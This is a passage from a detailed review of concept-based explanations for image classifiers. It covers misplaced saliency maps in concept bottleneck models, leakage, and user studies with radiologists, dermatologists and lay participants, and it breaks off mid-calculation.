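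This finding needs care because Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their contribution to the task label, which is the concept score times its weight. When they ranked by score alone, the top concept was present 84.3% of the time. In such a model, a negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. So "white throat" may have ranked first because the model scored it as absent and its absence counted towards "redstart". A user who sees only the ranked concept names would still misread the ranking.

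Furby found the same behaviour in ordinary concept bottleneck models that pass raw scores to f. He applied intersection over union to concepts instead of pixels, comparing the concepts labelled as present with those that contributed substantially to the task label. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.85 for bird models that first converted scores to values between 0 and 1. It was 0.10 or 0.25 for those that passed on raw scores, because these models mostly relied on which concepts were absent. With the conversion, f used sensible concepts to name the bird, so the misplaced maps concern g rather than f.

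The 2025 results confirm and quantify the earlier ones for a second type of model. But all three groups used the same collection of photographs, and its peculiarities matter a great deal.

### Why a model may ignore the named part

Suppose x₁ is 1 if a photograph shows a brown crown and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if it shows pointed wings and 0 if not. A very simple model scores the concept "brown crown" as

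c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If brown crowns and pointed wings always occur together in the training images, there are only two cases to fit. When both features are present, c should be 1, so w₁ + w₂ must equal 1. When both are absent, c is 0 whatever the weights. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) therefore all fit the training data perfectly. For a linear model like this one, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give each feature its contribution, w₁x₁ or w₂x₂. The resulting maps are all faithful to their models, but the first marks the crown, the second marks the crown and wings equally, and the third marks the wings.

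Ordinary training doesn't favour the crown. It changes each weight in proportion to the error and the value of the feature. The two features always have the same value, so both weights change by the same amount. Starting from zero, they end at 0.5 each. A second model trained to score "pointed wings" is given the same images with the same labels, so it ends with the same weights and map.

If the training images also include a bird with a brown crown and rounded wings, labelled 1 for "brown crown", then w₁ must be 1 and w₂ must be 0, so the map marks only the crown.

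Per-class annotation can push the weights the other way. Suppose a leaf hides the crown in one photograph, so that only the pointed wings are visible. The label for "brown crown" is still 1, because it comes from the species' list. Then the only weights that fit every label are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which ignore the crown.

The bird collection has both problems. Furby measured the correlation between each pair of its concepts and found an average close to zero (0.014), but some groups of concepts are strongly related. For example, a bird with brown underparts usually has a brown breast too. The labels are also wrong for many pictures. Male and female mallards share one list of concepts, although "white wings" fits only the male and "brown upperparts" only the female. As Furby and colleagues pointed out in 2023, a model trained on such lists learns which concepts belong to a species but not which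 ones are visible in a given photograph. Training therefore encourages it to predict a tail pattern even when the bird's tail is outside the frame.

Returning to per-image labels might not help with these birds. The collection originally had them, but they contained so many errors that Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote.

A third cause is leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated it on knee X-rays by training models with a single concept in the bottleneck. A comparison model given the concept's true value graded arthritis with an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. When they trained g and f together, the error was only 0.44 to 0.50. The concept score could not have supported such good grades unless it also carried other information about the arthritis. A faithful map of that score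 would also have to mark the parts of the knee that this information came from.

Margeloiu and colleagues recommend training a model's parts separately, because models trained this way did about as well as the comparison model, with errors of 0.58 to 0.79. But separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. Furby describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with handwritten digits, in which the only concepts were "is four" and "is five". They removed all fours and fives from the training images, so the concept scores should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. The model was still right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

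Measures of leakage can't replace a test of localisation. For one such measure, Furby trained small networks to predict every concept from the score of a single concept, and compared the result with how well the true labels predict one another. A value of 0 means the scores contain the same amount of information about other concepts as the labels do. The bird models had the best value, 0.125, although their maps were badly misplaced. The measure ignores relations that already exist in the labels. If brown crowns and brown backs occur together in the labels, a model can treat them as one concept without penalty.

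### Playing cards

Per-class annotation of the bird photographs produces both wrong labels and concepts that always occur together, so the two problems are hard to separate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) separated them in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* by using artificial pictures of three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the task label is the rank of the hand in a simple form of poker, such as "pair" or "flush". A card labelled "present" is always visible.

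They made three sets of 10,000 pictures. In the first, a program drew the cards at random from the full deck. In the second, it chose hands so that every rank occurred equally often, which made some combinations more frequent than others. The third set contained only 11 different cards in six fixed hands, one for each rank. For instance, every straight flush was the two, three and four of hearts. This set imitates per-class annotation, but without any wrong labels.

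They computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card the concept named. An even spread would put 33% on each card. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of the same shape without concept labels. The concept accuracies in the table come from Furby's later thesis, which repeats the experiment.

| Training pictures | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the named card |
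|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.9% | mostly 70–80% |
| Balanced hands | 99.96% | mostly 70–80% |
| Six fixed hands | 99.98% | low for most cards, high for three |
| Balanced hands, no concept labels | 50% | about 30–40% |

When the card combinations varied, the maps from a standard concept bottleneck model marked the right card without any special training. Fixed hands were enough on their own to make most of the maps miss it, even though every label was correct. The table also shows that concept accuracy can't be used to detect this problem, since the models with misplaced maps predicted the concepts slightly more accurately than the others.

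Furby and colleagues attribute the exceptions to which cards appear together. The two and four of hearts appear only together, so the model can't learn from the data which pixels belong to which concept. The four of clubs appears in two different hands, and its map was correct. But this explanation is incomplete, because the four of diamonds also appears in two hands and its map missed the card. With only six hands, a network can recognise the hand from any card that identifies it and infer the other cards from that. Inferring a card this way is harder, but still possible, when the card appears in several hands.

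An overlap score can make a model look better than it is. The map for the five of clubs put most of the relevance on that card, but so did the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts, which appear in the same hand. The model had apparently used the five of clubs to recognise all three cards. Checking only the "five of clubs" map would not have revealed this, so a researcher has to compare the maps of different concepts for the same picture.

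The fixed hands also produced leakage. A small network could accurately predict whether the six of diamonds was in the picture from the score for the four of clubs, even though the two cards never share a hand. A score can carry more information than a 0-or-1 label because it can take any value in between. A model could, for example, give the four of clubs a score of 0.02 when the six of diamonds is present and 0.10 when neither card is. Both scores mean the four is "absent", but the difference between them is enough to tell whether the six is present.

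### Chest X-rays

Furby and colleagues ran a more realistic test on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The concepts were 13 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and each image had its own list of findings. The lists contained errors, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports and the researchers counted every uncertain finding as present. Two radiologists had outlined the findings in a set of test images.

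The maps differed clearly between findings. In one example, the maps for fluid around the lungs and for collapsed lung tissue fell mostly within the radiologists' outlines, while the map for an enlarged heart covered part of the heart. The map for "support devices", such as a pacemaker, missed the device, but the model had scored this concept as absent.

Furby and colleagues then imitated per-class annotation by keeping only images with the most common combination of three, four or five findings. The model had no way to distinguish findings that always appeared together, so the maps for all findings in an image now highlighted similar areas. The scores were almost identical too, at 0.867, 0.864 and 0.868 in one image with three findings.

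The measured difference was smaller than these examples suggest. The average share of positive values inside the outlines reached just under 40% with per-image labels, compared with 20% to 30% in Furby's thesis for the models with fixed combinations. Per-image labels gave better maps for collapsed lung tissue but worse ones for "lung opacity", a general term for a cloudy area. Furby suspects that the models with fixed combinations used the cloudy area to predict every finding, which would make the lung opacity map look good, as with the five of clubs.

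The comparison is also less controlled than the one with cards. The sets with fixed combinations were much smaller (the smallest had 636 images), and the models trained on them got 56% to 65% of concepts right, compared with about 75% for models trained on per-image labels. Some of the difference between the maps may come from the weaker models.

The maps are also open to doubt because Furby and colleagues made them with Guided Grad-CAM. This method multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, which failed the original randomisation test. The shares of positive and negative values inside the outlines were nearly the same, so the colours did little to show whether an area counted for or against a finding.

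Furby concludes from the three collections that maps land on the named feature if the labels match what is visible and concepts occur in many different combinations. Per-image annotation makes both conditions much easier to meet, but the four of clubs shows that it is not strictly necessary. The card results support this conclusion strongly, and the X-ray results support it less clearly.

### Is the model at fault, or the map?

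A map may be misplaced because the model relied on the wrong part of the image, or because it relied on the right part and the map method failed to show this. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that the methods might be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models. If they are right, a misplaced map may make users distrust a sound prediction.

The methods account for some of the error. Furby and colleagues computed the distances on the bird photographs for a single model, so the extra third in distance for integrated gradients must come from the method, as must the matching maps that Furby got with a single propagation rule. But layer-wise relevance propagation missed the right part of the bird with the same mix of rules that marked the right playing card, so it can evidently find a small feature when the model uses one.

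Better evidence comes from tests that involve no map at all. In his thesis, Furby covered parts of the image with black and recorded which concept predictions changed, a method he adapted from Heidemann and colleagues (2023) and Raman and colleagues (2024). He started from the images in which the model had correctly predicted concept i, covered the region of concept j, and computed

R(i | j) = share of these predictions that change from "present" to "absent"

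If the model uses only the named feature, covering the crown should change "brown crown" and nothing else.

In the bird images, covering a body part with a circle that reached to the next recorded part changed 13.1% of predictions, and a circle half that size changed 5.8%. The rate was similar whichever part was covered, so the prediction of "brown crown" depended no more on the crown than on other parts of the bird. Covering nearly the whole bird changed nearly all predictions, which suggests that the maps that spread over the entire animal were roughly faithful. The experiment also shows directly that the models make predictions about parts that nobody can see.

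With the random and balanced cards, covering a card changed the prediction for that card and barely affected the other two. When Furby covered two cards, usually only the third was still predicted "present". With the six fixed hands, covering the named card left most predictions unchanged. The exceptions were the fours of clubs and spades and the five of clubs, the same three cards that had received a large share of relevance on their own maps, so two quite different methods identified the same cards.

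Covering parts of an image also has weaknesses. The model still predicted "black underparts" and "black upper tail" when Furby covered either the named part or every other part of the bird, because a black circle looks like a black feather. A circle around the crown may also hide some of the forehead. And covering can miss a feature that the model uses but doesn't need. In the linear example with weights of 0.5 each, covering the crown halves the score from 1 to 0.5, but the prediction is still "present". Something similar may have happened with the two of hearts, whose prediction stayed the same whichever single card Furby covered. He concludes that the model could recognise it from more than one source.

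None of these objections explains why the cards with varied combinations passed both tests while the birds failed both. The birds failed mostly because of the model and the labels it learned from.

### Tidy maps around the edge of a lesion

Even a map that looks well placed may mark something other than what an expert would look at. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from skin images. Its method explains a trained classifier without changing it. For each class, a language model proposes 25 concept names. A second model, trained on images and their captions, estimates how well each name fits each location in the image. The method then looks for directions in the classifier's activations that match these estimates. It resembles CRAFT, except that it starts with the names.

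The maps looked well placed on everyday photographs with an ordinary convolutional network. The map for "maple neck" repeatedly marked the neck of an electric guitar. The same method produced diffuse maps with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. Maps for colours were better, and the one for "yellow peel" marked the banana. Akash and colleagues present this as a negative result and argue that transformers need their own method.

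For skin, the classifier was a convolutional network trained on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of seven kinds of lesion. It was fairly good, with a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, and the maps were coherent and consistent from image to image. But the maps mostly traced the border of the lesion and the skin around it. In an ordinary mole, "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring around the edge and left the pigmented centre blank. In a melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" fell on the margin and the neighbouring skin. The concepts fell on the body of the lesion only for basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer.

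Some of these maps arguably mark the right place. One would look for an irregular shape at the lesion's edge, and redness that surrounds a lesion is outside it by definition. The ring for "fluid filled" around a vascular lesion is harder to defend. The larger problem is that, according to Akash and colleagues, dermatologists give most weight to structure inside the lesion, such as the network of pigment and the variation in colour, and the maps hardly marked it.

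The classifier itself seems to have used the inside of the lesion. Akash and colleagues removed the most important concepts from its activations and measured how much its predictions suffered, with a higher score meaning that the concepts mattered more. The score was 0.954 for photographs of the retina, where signs of disease occupy small, distinct spots, and 0.418 for skin. They interpret the low score for skin as a result of the same failure, because removing the concepts at the border left the evidence inside the lesion intact and so changed the prediction little.

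That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because CRAFT and a related method called FACE, which don't start from concept names, scored even lower on the same skin images, at 0.366 and 0.254. Skin lesions may be hard for any method that splits a prediction into concepts, perhaps because the evidence in them is less concentrated than in the retina. Akash and colleagues advise reading their skin maps as a rough guide to where the classifier's evidence lies, not as a complete account of its clinical reasoning.

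## Can people read the right concept from a map?

Even if a map marks exactly the pixels a model used, a person still has to recognise the concept and understand how the model used it, which are separate abilities. In a set of bird photographs, for example, someone might notice that the bright patches all lie on feet but not know whether, or how strongly, the feet counted towards the species the model named.

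People can recognise a concept without knowing how the model used it. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built BotCL, a concept bottleneck model that learns its own concepts during training. The concepts have no names, so BotCL displays each one as a set of photographs with a map on top. In a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, one map covered the head and another the feet, both easy to recognise. The researchers switched off one concept at a time and searched the collection for the birds with the most similar concept scores. Without the head concept, the search returned more birds with black heads. Without the feet concept, it returned the same eight photographs as before. Most species share the feet concept, so it hardly helps to tell them apart, but its map doesn't show this.

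Recognising a concept can also be hard because a model may respond to something that is missing. In handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues traced one concept to the absence of the stroke that would close the top of a 7 into a circle. A viewer who sees a bright patch on blank paper may well not guess this. Most users of a concept map have no way to check such a guess, but the researchers did, because this version of BotCL also redraws each digit from its concept scores. When they set the score to 0, a circle appeared at the top of the 7, and the digit looked more like a 9.

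### The picture or the caption

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can tell from label maps what a network relied on. They added written captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to recognise a cab, for example, either from the picture or from the word "cab". Anyone can tell a caption from a picture, so participants only had to judge which of the two mattered more to the network.

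To score people's judgements, the researchers needed to know whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They trained four networks with different levels of caption noise, from 0%, where every caption named the object correctly, to 100%, where random words replaced every caption. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the picture should still do well, and one that had relied on the caption should fail. All four networks did well on cabs, so the researchers counted the picture as more important for that class. Results for cucumbers were mixed, as networks trained with noisier captions were better at recognising them without captions.

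The test gives only an approximate ground truth. A network that learned to use both the image and the caption would pass it, even if it relied on the caption whenever there was one. This is most likely at 0% noise, where the caption always matches the image. At 100% noise there is little doubt that the network used the image, because a random word can't help it identify a cab.

Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at maps for the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each pairing of the three classes with two map methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were on ten-point scales, and then rated their own confidence.

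The workers identified the more important clue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fifty workers did six tasks each, and guessing would often produce 52% in a sample of 300 judgements. The workers also felt very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence didn't indicate whether they had read the map correctly.

For cabs at 0% noise, the workers thought the caption mattered more than the picture. They may have been partly right, since this network could have used both clues. At 100% noise, however, the picture was the only useful clue, and the workers saw no difference in importance between the two. Whenever one map method led workers to the right answer, the other did not, so two people could study the same network and photographs with different methods and reach different conclusions.

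Kim and colleagues propose a number in place of the map. Their method, TCAV, uses example images to find a direction v for a concept in the network's activations, as the post-hoc concept bottleneck does. For each photograph x of a class, it calculates how fast the raw score h for that class changes as the activations f(x) move in this direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive. For example, if a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

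In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched the networks' accuracy on images without captions. The concept a network relied on could therefore be measured, but the workers did not learn it from the maps. They never saw the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand the scores any better than the maps.

### Forecasting the network's answer

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* tested how well people knew a network by asking them to predict its output. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, had to say whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs with the network's answers: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw label maps for these 12 examples, but nobody saw a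 map for the new photograph.

With maps, 60.7% of forecasts were correct, compared with 55.1% without them, a gain of less than one correct forecast in 14. If the maps had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 22 experiments. Confidence was about the same in all groups, so here the maps slightly improved people's forecasts without making them more confident.

The forecasts were poor in absolute terms. The network detected an animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The participants didn't know how often the network detected an animal, but the comparison shows how little they could predict.

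They did especially badly on the network's mistakes. They forecast its answer correctly 79.4% of the time when it was right, but only 46.9% of the time for false alarms and 36.7% for misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8%, both also below 50%.) They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the photographs so that it was right in only 42.9%. The researchers are cautious about this pattern because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly found no animal.

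The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants were also asked which features they thought the network was sensitive to. In the group with maps, 83.9% of the features named were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and people mentioned the background and colours more often.

Seeing a horse's legs highlighted on a map doesn't tell a person how the network will respond to the next horse. The map doesn't show how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden, or whether the network would recognise them from another angle. It also can't mark properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting, and the researchers suspect that it may draw attention away from them. When the network misses an animal, the map often highlights almost nothing, because the network detected little evidence of one. The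 viewer then has to work out what was missing, as with the absent stroke in the 7.

### Radiologists looking at marked areas

Experts know more about their images than online workers do, so they might recognise what a map marks even if it has no label. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested this with 36 radiologists at a conference. They used lung CT scans from ten malignant and ten benign cases, and an existing AI tool that scores how likely a scan is to show cancer. Software made the maps by covering one small block of the scan at a time and recording how much the score changed. The radiologists saw a single slice of each scan with its map, drew boxes around the areas they considered important, and described those areas in the words they would use in a medical report.

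The researchers grouped the 1,009 descriptions into 41 areas. The radiologists who described an area all agreed on its main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five of the 41 (12%).

This figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. An area received about 25 descriptions on average. If each radiologist independently chose the usual label 95% of the time, all 25 would agree in only 28% of areas. Among cases the AI had classified correctly, average agreement was 72% for benign cases and 70% for malignant ones. Among those it had misclassified, average agreement was 66% and 50%, but there were only five such cases, so these differences could easily be due to chance. For several blood vessels, agreement was almost perfect.

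The study measured recognition only by how consistent the descriptions were. The AI tool had no concept scores, so there was no correct label to compare the descriptions with. A radiologist who writes "vessel" is naming anatomy, but the AI may have responded to the vessel's brightness or its round cross-section. Even perfect agreement would not show how the AI used the area.

The study also can't show how much of the disagreement came from the maps, because no group of radiologists described the same areas without them. Gandomkar and colleagues point out that a single slice lacks information radiologists often need. The radiologists knew how the AI had classified each case. For the three benign cases it had classified as malignant, they used terms that suggest cancer, such as "spiculated" and "lobulated", significantly more often than for the other benign cases. These nodules may have looked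 more suspicious, which would also explain the AI's mistake, or knowing the AI's classification may have influenced the radiologists' choice of words.

Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that marking an area may not be enough, and suggest matching the maps with terms from existing radiology reports. A map of a named concept already has such a term. Discovered concepts have no names, so users have to rely on example images instead.

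### The same concept with and without its map

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran a study that separates the effect of the map from that of the example images. They randomly picked 100 concepts discovered in an early layer of their model, FaCT, and 100 discovered in a late layer. They showed each concept as the ten photographs that activated it most strongly, in one version with maps and in another without. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. No volunteer saw both versions of the same concept, so what they learned from one could not affect their rating of the other.

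On average, concepts received higher ratings with their maps, by about half a point for early-layer concepts and less for late-layer ones. This makes sense because late-layer concepts are often whole objects or scenes, such as a ping-pong ball or a shoreline, which people can spot in the photographs without help. Early-layer concepts are more often simple patterns such as curves, which appear somewhere in almost any photograph. The rating for one concept, upward-facing curves, rose by 2.5 points with the map, but the researchers selected it as one of the four early-layer concepts with the largest gains.

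The half-point gain also needs correcting. The paper's text describes it as the average for early-layer concepts, but the figure caption limits the comparison to concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the map. Selecting concepts this way can produce an apparent gain even if the maps have no effect. The 38 volunteers were split into ten groups, and only one group, about four people, rated each version of a concept. Suppose a concept deserves a 3 with or without its map. By chance, the four people who see it without the map might rate it 2, 2, 3 and 3, an average of 2.5, so it is included in the comparison. Four other people then rate it with the map and, on average, will give it a 3, so the concept appears to gain half a point.

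Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The maps may still have had an effect, and regression to the mean can't easily explain why the gain was larger for early layers unless their ratings also varied more. But the true gain for the selected concepts is probably smaller than half a point, and that number doesn't measure the effect on concepts that people already understood from the photographs alone.

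The study also measured how recognisable a concept seemed, but did not check whether people had identified it correctly. A good map should sometimes lower the rating by ruling out a wrong reading. In the instructions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed a set of photographs that seem to have the colour black in common, but the maps mark only some of the black areas, so "black" can't be the right reading. A volunteer who saw only the photographs might have rated this concept 4, and one who also saw the maps might have rated it 2. The study would have recorded the lower rating as a loss, even though the map had corrected a mistake.

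However, the volunteers apparently gave higher ratings to concepts whose marked regions looked alike across images. The researchers measured this similarity automatically with a separate vision network and compared the resulting ranking of concepts with each volunteer's. For late-layer concepts, the two rankings were positively correlated for all 38 volunteers, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. The volunteers did not see how much each concept contributed to the task label, so the study did not test whether they could tell how the model used it.

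### When a language model supplies the name

Researchers usually name discovered concepts by hand. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) instead uses GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images. For each photograph, the software uses the method of Achtibat and colleagues to find the five channels that contributed most to an image classifier's prediction. GPT-4o receives example images for each channel and describes what they have in common. It then receives the original photograph with a map for the channel, and explains how the concept appears in the photograph and how it relates to the prediction.

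Twenty-one volunteers assessed the results for eight photographs. For each of the 40 concepts, they saw the map, the example images and the text, and responded to four statements with "agree", "not sure" or "disagree". The table gives the share who agreed.

| Statement | All concepts | Most relevant concept | Other four concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the pattern marked in the example images | 78% | 94% | 70–77% |
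| The description identifies the marked areas in the original photograph | 61% | 85% | 52–58% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% | 92% | 58–63% |
| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 92% | 56–58% |

The volunteers had the most trouble matching the description to the map on the original photograph. 61% agreed that the two matched, and 26% disagreed. Kůr and colleagues interpret this as doubt about whether the maps showed the concept in the right place. But the statement was about the description, so a volunteer may also have disagreed because GPT-4o's description was wrong, even though the map was correct.

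Agreement may have been high for the most relevant concept because people hardly needed a map to agree with it. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a lizard that the classifier labelled "American chameleon", the most relevant concept was "lizards", and the map marked the lizard. The lower-ranked concepts were harder. For example, the map for "circular holes or openings" marked the lizard's eye.

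Volunteers who doubted the match with the marked areas also tended to doubt the statements that followed. Among the responses that accepted the description of the example images, 74% also called the explanation useful. This share was 89% when the volunteer also accepted the match and, as calculated from these percentages, only about 35% when the volunteer did not. Kůr and colleagues conclude that accurate localisation is a bottleneck for trust in the explanation. That is plausible, but some volunteers may simply have been more critical than others and less inclined to agree with any of the statements. To test whether the map caused the doubt, the researchers would have needed to show the same text with a better map or with none.

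The first two statements concern recognition. The last concerns how the model used the concept, but it only measures whether people felt they understood this. That feeling may be mistaken, because GPT-4o can write a convincing explanation without any information about why the model made its prediction. In one example, GPT-4o described a concept as "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel", while the map marked the French fries in a photograph labelled "cheeseburger". Its explanation was that fries are shaped like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers.

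The explanation may be correct, but GPT-4o had instructions to look for features that the concept and the marked area share, and then for things that often occur together in real life. It could also answer that the concept was absent. With such rules, a capable language model can find a sensible link between many descriptions and maps, whatever the classifier did. The volunteers' agreement therefore shows that the explanations were plausible. Testing what the volunteers knew about the classifier would have required asking them, for instance, whether it would still answer "cheeseburger" without the fries.

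### Matching a marked region to a concept

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) checked people's answers instead of asking for their opinion. Like the method of Akash and colleagues, ConEx starts with concept names from a language model, such as "yellow beak", and looks for matching directions in a classifier's activations. Unlike that method, it first uses other software to find each feature in photographs and cut it out. The researchers compared its concepts with those of two methods that don't start from words. ACE cuts images into segments and groups the segments that produce similar activations in the network. Multi-dimensional concept discovery, or MCD, groups the network's activations and describes each concept by several directions.

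Fifty-eight participants saw photographs in which one concept was highlighted. For each photograph, they picked the matching concept from five candidates of the same class, shown below it as example images. They also said which candidates they found recognisable and described those in one or two words. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were with a standard word-comparison tool. If the concepts are good, different people's descriptions of the same concept should be more alike than descriptions of different concepts.

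| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts that participants found recognisable | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions for the same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ConEx beat the other two methods on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. It is harder to tell how far above chance the matching results are, because participants could select up to three of the five candidates. A single random pick would be right 20% of the time, but if an answer counted as correct whenever the right candidate was among the picks, someone who always chose three at random would score 60%.

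The MCD results show that people can find concepts recognisable and still confuse them. Participants called 62.3% of its concepts recognisable, which is no worse than for ACE, but they matched far fewer of them correctly. This may be because descriptions of different MCD concepts resembled each other more than those for either of the other methods (last row). A participant who sees fur in three of the five candidates will recognise all three and still not know which one the highlighted region belongs to. Ratings alone, which are all that the FaCT study collected, would not have revealed this confusion.

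The way MCD draws its maps may be part of the problem. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, note that MCD enlarges a coarse grid, as Grad-CAM does, and that the resulting blocky regions often don't follow the edges of objects. They replaced the grid with segments from a tool that outlines objects precisely. In their user study, this version's concepts were easier to understand than those of MCD and ACE. Both studies therefore support using cleanly outlined regions, but neither shows that the outlines alone made the difference, because the new methods also changed how the concepts were found.

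The ConEx study can't show what a map adds to a concept, because all participants saw highlighted regions, whichever method had produced them. The FaCT study did compare results with and without highlighting, but unlike the ConEx study, it had no correct answers to check responses against.

The ConEx study also measured only recognition. A participant who sees a highlighted beak can pick the candidate that shows other beaks without knowing anything about the classifier. ConEx itself calculates how the classifier used each concept. It multiplies a map of where the concept appears by a map of what counted towards the task label, so a region stays bright only if both values are high. It also blanks out the concept and records how far the probability of the label falls. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the concept gets a weight of 0.25, because the label has lost a quarter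 of its probability. The matching task did not require participants to estimate this weight or predict the classifier's answer with the beak removed.

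## What happened when dermatologists and card players used a concept model with maps?

In two studies published in 2025, Furby and colleagues asked people to make decisions with the help of a concept bottleneck model. Twelve dermatologists made diagnoses from photographs, and 104 lay people played blackjack. In both studies, some participants saw the model's concept predictions with sliders for changing them, and others also saw a saliency map for each concept.

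### Ten photographs and twelve doctors

The skin specialists were doctors, consultants and trainees from across Wales, and all said they could diagnose skin diseases from images. Each judged the same ten photographs in random order. Every photograph showed either a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The researchers chose two conditions that look clearly different because the specialists had no patient history and only one picture of each lesion.

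A dermatologist at the University Hospital of Wales advised on the design. As Furby explains in his thesis, a doctor would not normally tell a patient only that a lesion is "malignant" or "benign", so the researchers asked for a diagnosis. The model had learned only those two labels, so they renamed them on the screen. This worked because all the malignant lesions among the ten were melanomas and all the benign ones were keratoses.

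The model was trained on Skincon, a collection of 3,886 individually annotated skin photographs, and predicted 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". On test photographs, 91.2% of its concept predictions and 88.5% of its task labels were correct. It labeled only seven of the ten study photographs correctly, so each doctor saw three wrong suggestions.

The screen showed the photograph, the suggested diagnosis and a scrollable list of concepts, with the highest scores at the top. The doctor could intervene on each concept with a slider, and the suggested diagnosis updated immediately. The doctor then chose a diagnosis and stated whether the AI's suggestion, the detected concepts or neither had influenced the choice. The software logged 2,051 concepts as seen, an average of 17 of the 22 per photograph, so most of the list at least appeared on the screen.

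Beside each score, half of the doctors also saw a concept map made with Guided Grad-CAM, the method from the chest X-ray experiment. Furby and colleagues did not measure whether these maps marked the right part of the lesion.

No doctor worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. Every doctor with maps also had sliders, so the study also can't show how maps would affect someone who had no other way to explore the model.

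### Four more correct answers

The doctors with maps were right more often. The paper reports percentages, but with 60 diagnoses per group they convert directly into counts:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 45 of 60 (75.0%) | 49 of 60 (81.7%) |
| Melanomas diagnosed correctly | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Keratoses diagnosed correctly | 20 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Diagnoses equal to the model's first suggestion | 46 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
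| Interventions | 82 | 11 |

The gain of 6.7 percentage points comes from four answers, three of them on melanomas. If maps made no difference, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time (one-tailed p = 0.09). This test counts only chance differences in the expected direction, and a test that also allowed for maps doing harm would give a p-value about twice as high.

Given the standard errors of 3.4 and 3.1 points, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 17. With six doctors per group, one unusually skilled doctor could account for much of the gap. Furby and colleagues say the result indicates that maps help decision-making, but acknowledge that the study is too small to establish this. A study would need roughly two dozen doctors per group to have a good chance of detecting a true gain as large as the one they observed.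 It would also need more photographs, because a benefit seen on one of ten lesions may not recur in another ten.

The doctors agreed with the model almost equally often in both groups, 49 times without maps and 48 times with them (p = 0.59). These counts include agreement with any diagnosis the model showed, before or after an intervention. If maps changed how much these doctors trusted the model, the study was too small to detect the change.

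### How many wrong suggestions did the doctors accept?

The paper doesn't report over-reliance directly, but its totals give a minimum for how often doctors accepted a wrong suggestion. Twelve doctors judged ten photographs each, making 120 decisions. The model's first suggestion was right in 84 of them, and the doctors gave the same diagnosis as that suggestion in 93. Even if they accepted every correct suggestion, they also accepted at least 9 wrong ones.

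Because the doctors chose between only two diagnoses, the number can be worked out more closely. Among the 60 decisions in each group, 18 involved a wrong suggestion. Let W be the number of these that the doctors accepted. They then answered the other 18 − W correctly. When the model was right, agreeing with it and being correct were the same thing, so those cases cancel out:

agreements − correct answers = W − (18 − W) = 2W − 18

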